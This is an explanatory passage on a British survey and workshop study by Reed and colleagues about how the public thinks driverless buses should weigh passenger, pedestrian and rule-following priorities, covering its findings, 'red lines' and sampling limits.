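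The researchers first ran an online survey in Britain in late 2022, recruiting mainly through Facebook. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree), and the analysis used 1,502 good-quality responses. Fifteen people then attended one of two workshops in London, each about three hours long, where they discussed scenarios about risk, road safety and data, and ranked eight values.

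| Statement in the survey | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, the bus should put its passengers first | 5.23 |
| The bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if passengers risk injury | 6.96 |
| The bus should break traffic rules if this avoids a collision | 7.32 |

Respondents disagreed more than the averages show. A quarter of them chose the midpoint on whether the bus should put passengers first, and the rest were spread across the scale. The answers also can't be used to calculate an occupant weight, because the pedestrian statement compares avoiding a collision with only a risk of injury to passengers.

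In the workshops, participants ranked other people's safety highest on average, just ahead of trust, and passengers' safety fourth. One participant explained that people outside the bus should come first because they hadn't chosen to take the risk. This reason is more useful to a policymaker than a stored weight of 0.3 because other people can examine and dispute it.

Survey respondents mostly wanted the bus to break traffic rules to avoid a collision, whereas workshop participants thought obeying the rules was essential. The two groups may have had different situations in mind, since the first workshop scenario was about a bus stuck in traffic.

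Reed and colleagues found broad support for several "red lines": driverless vehicles should make roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally and never take risks to save time or money. Everyone in the workshops rejected a cheaper bus with lower safety standards, which suggests they would also dislike taxi discounts for passengers who waive their protection. However, people recruited through Facebook and 15 Londoners don't represent the whole country, so the project is better evidence that public deliberation is workable than of what Britain would decide.

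Reed and colleagues conclude that, on many topics, people's views differ too much for them to agree on a mathematical description of how vehicles should behave. They recommend showing people simulated scenarios in future, because workshop participants often understood the same written scenario differently. Clearer scenarios could remove misunderstandings, but some disagreement about values would probably remain, and a legislature or regulator would still have to choose the numbers in the description.
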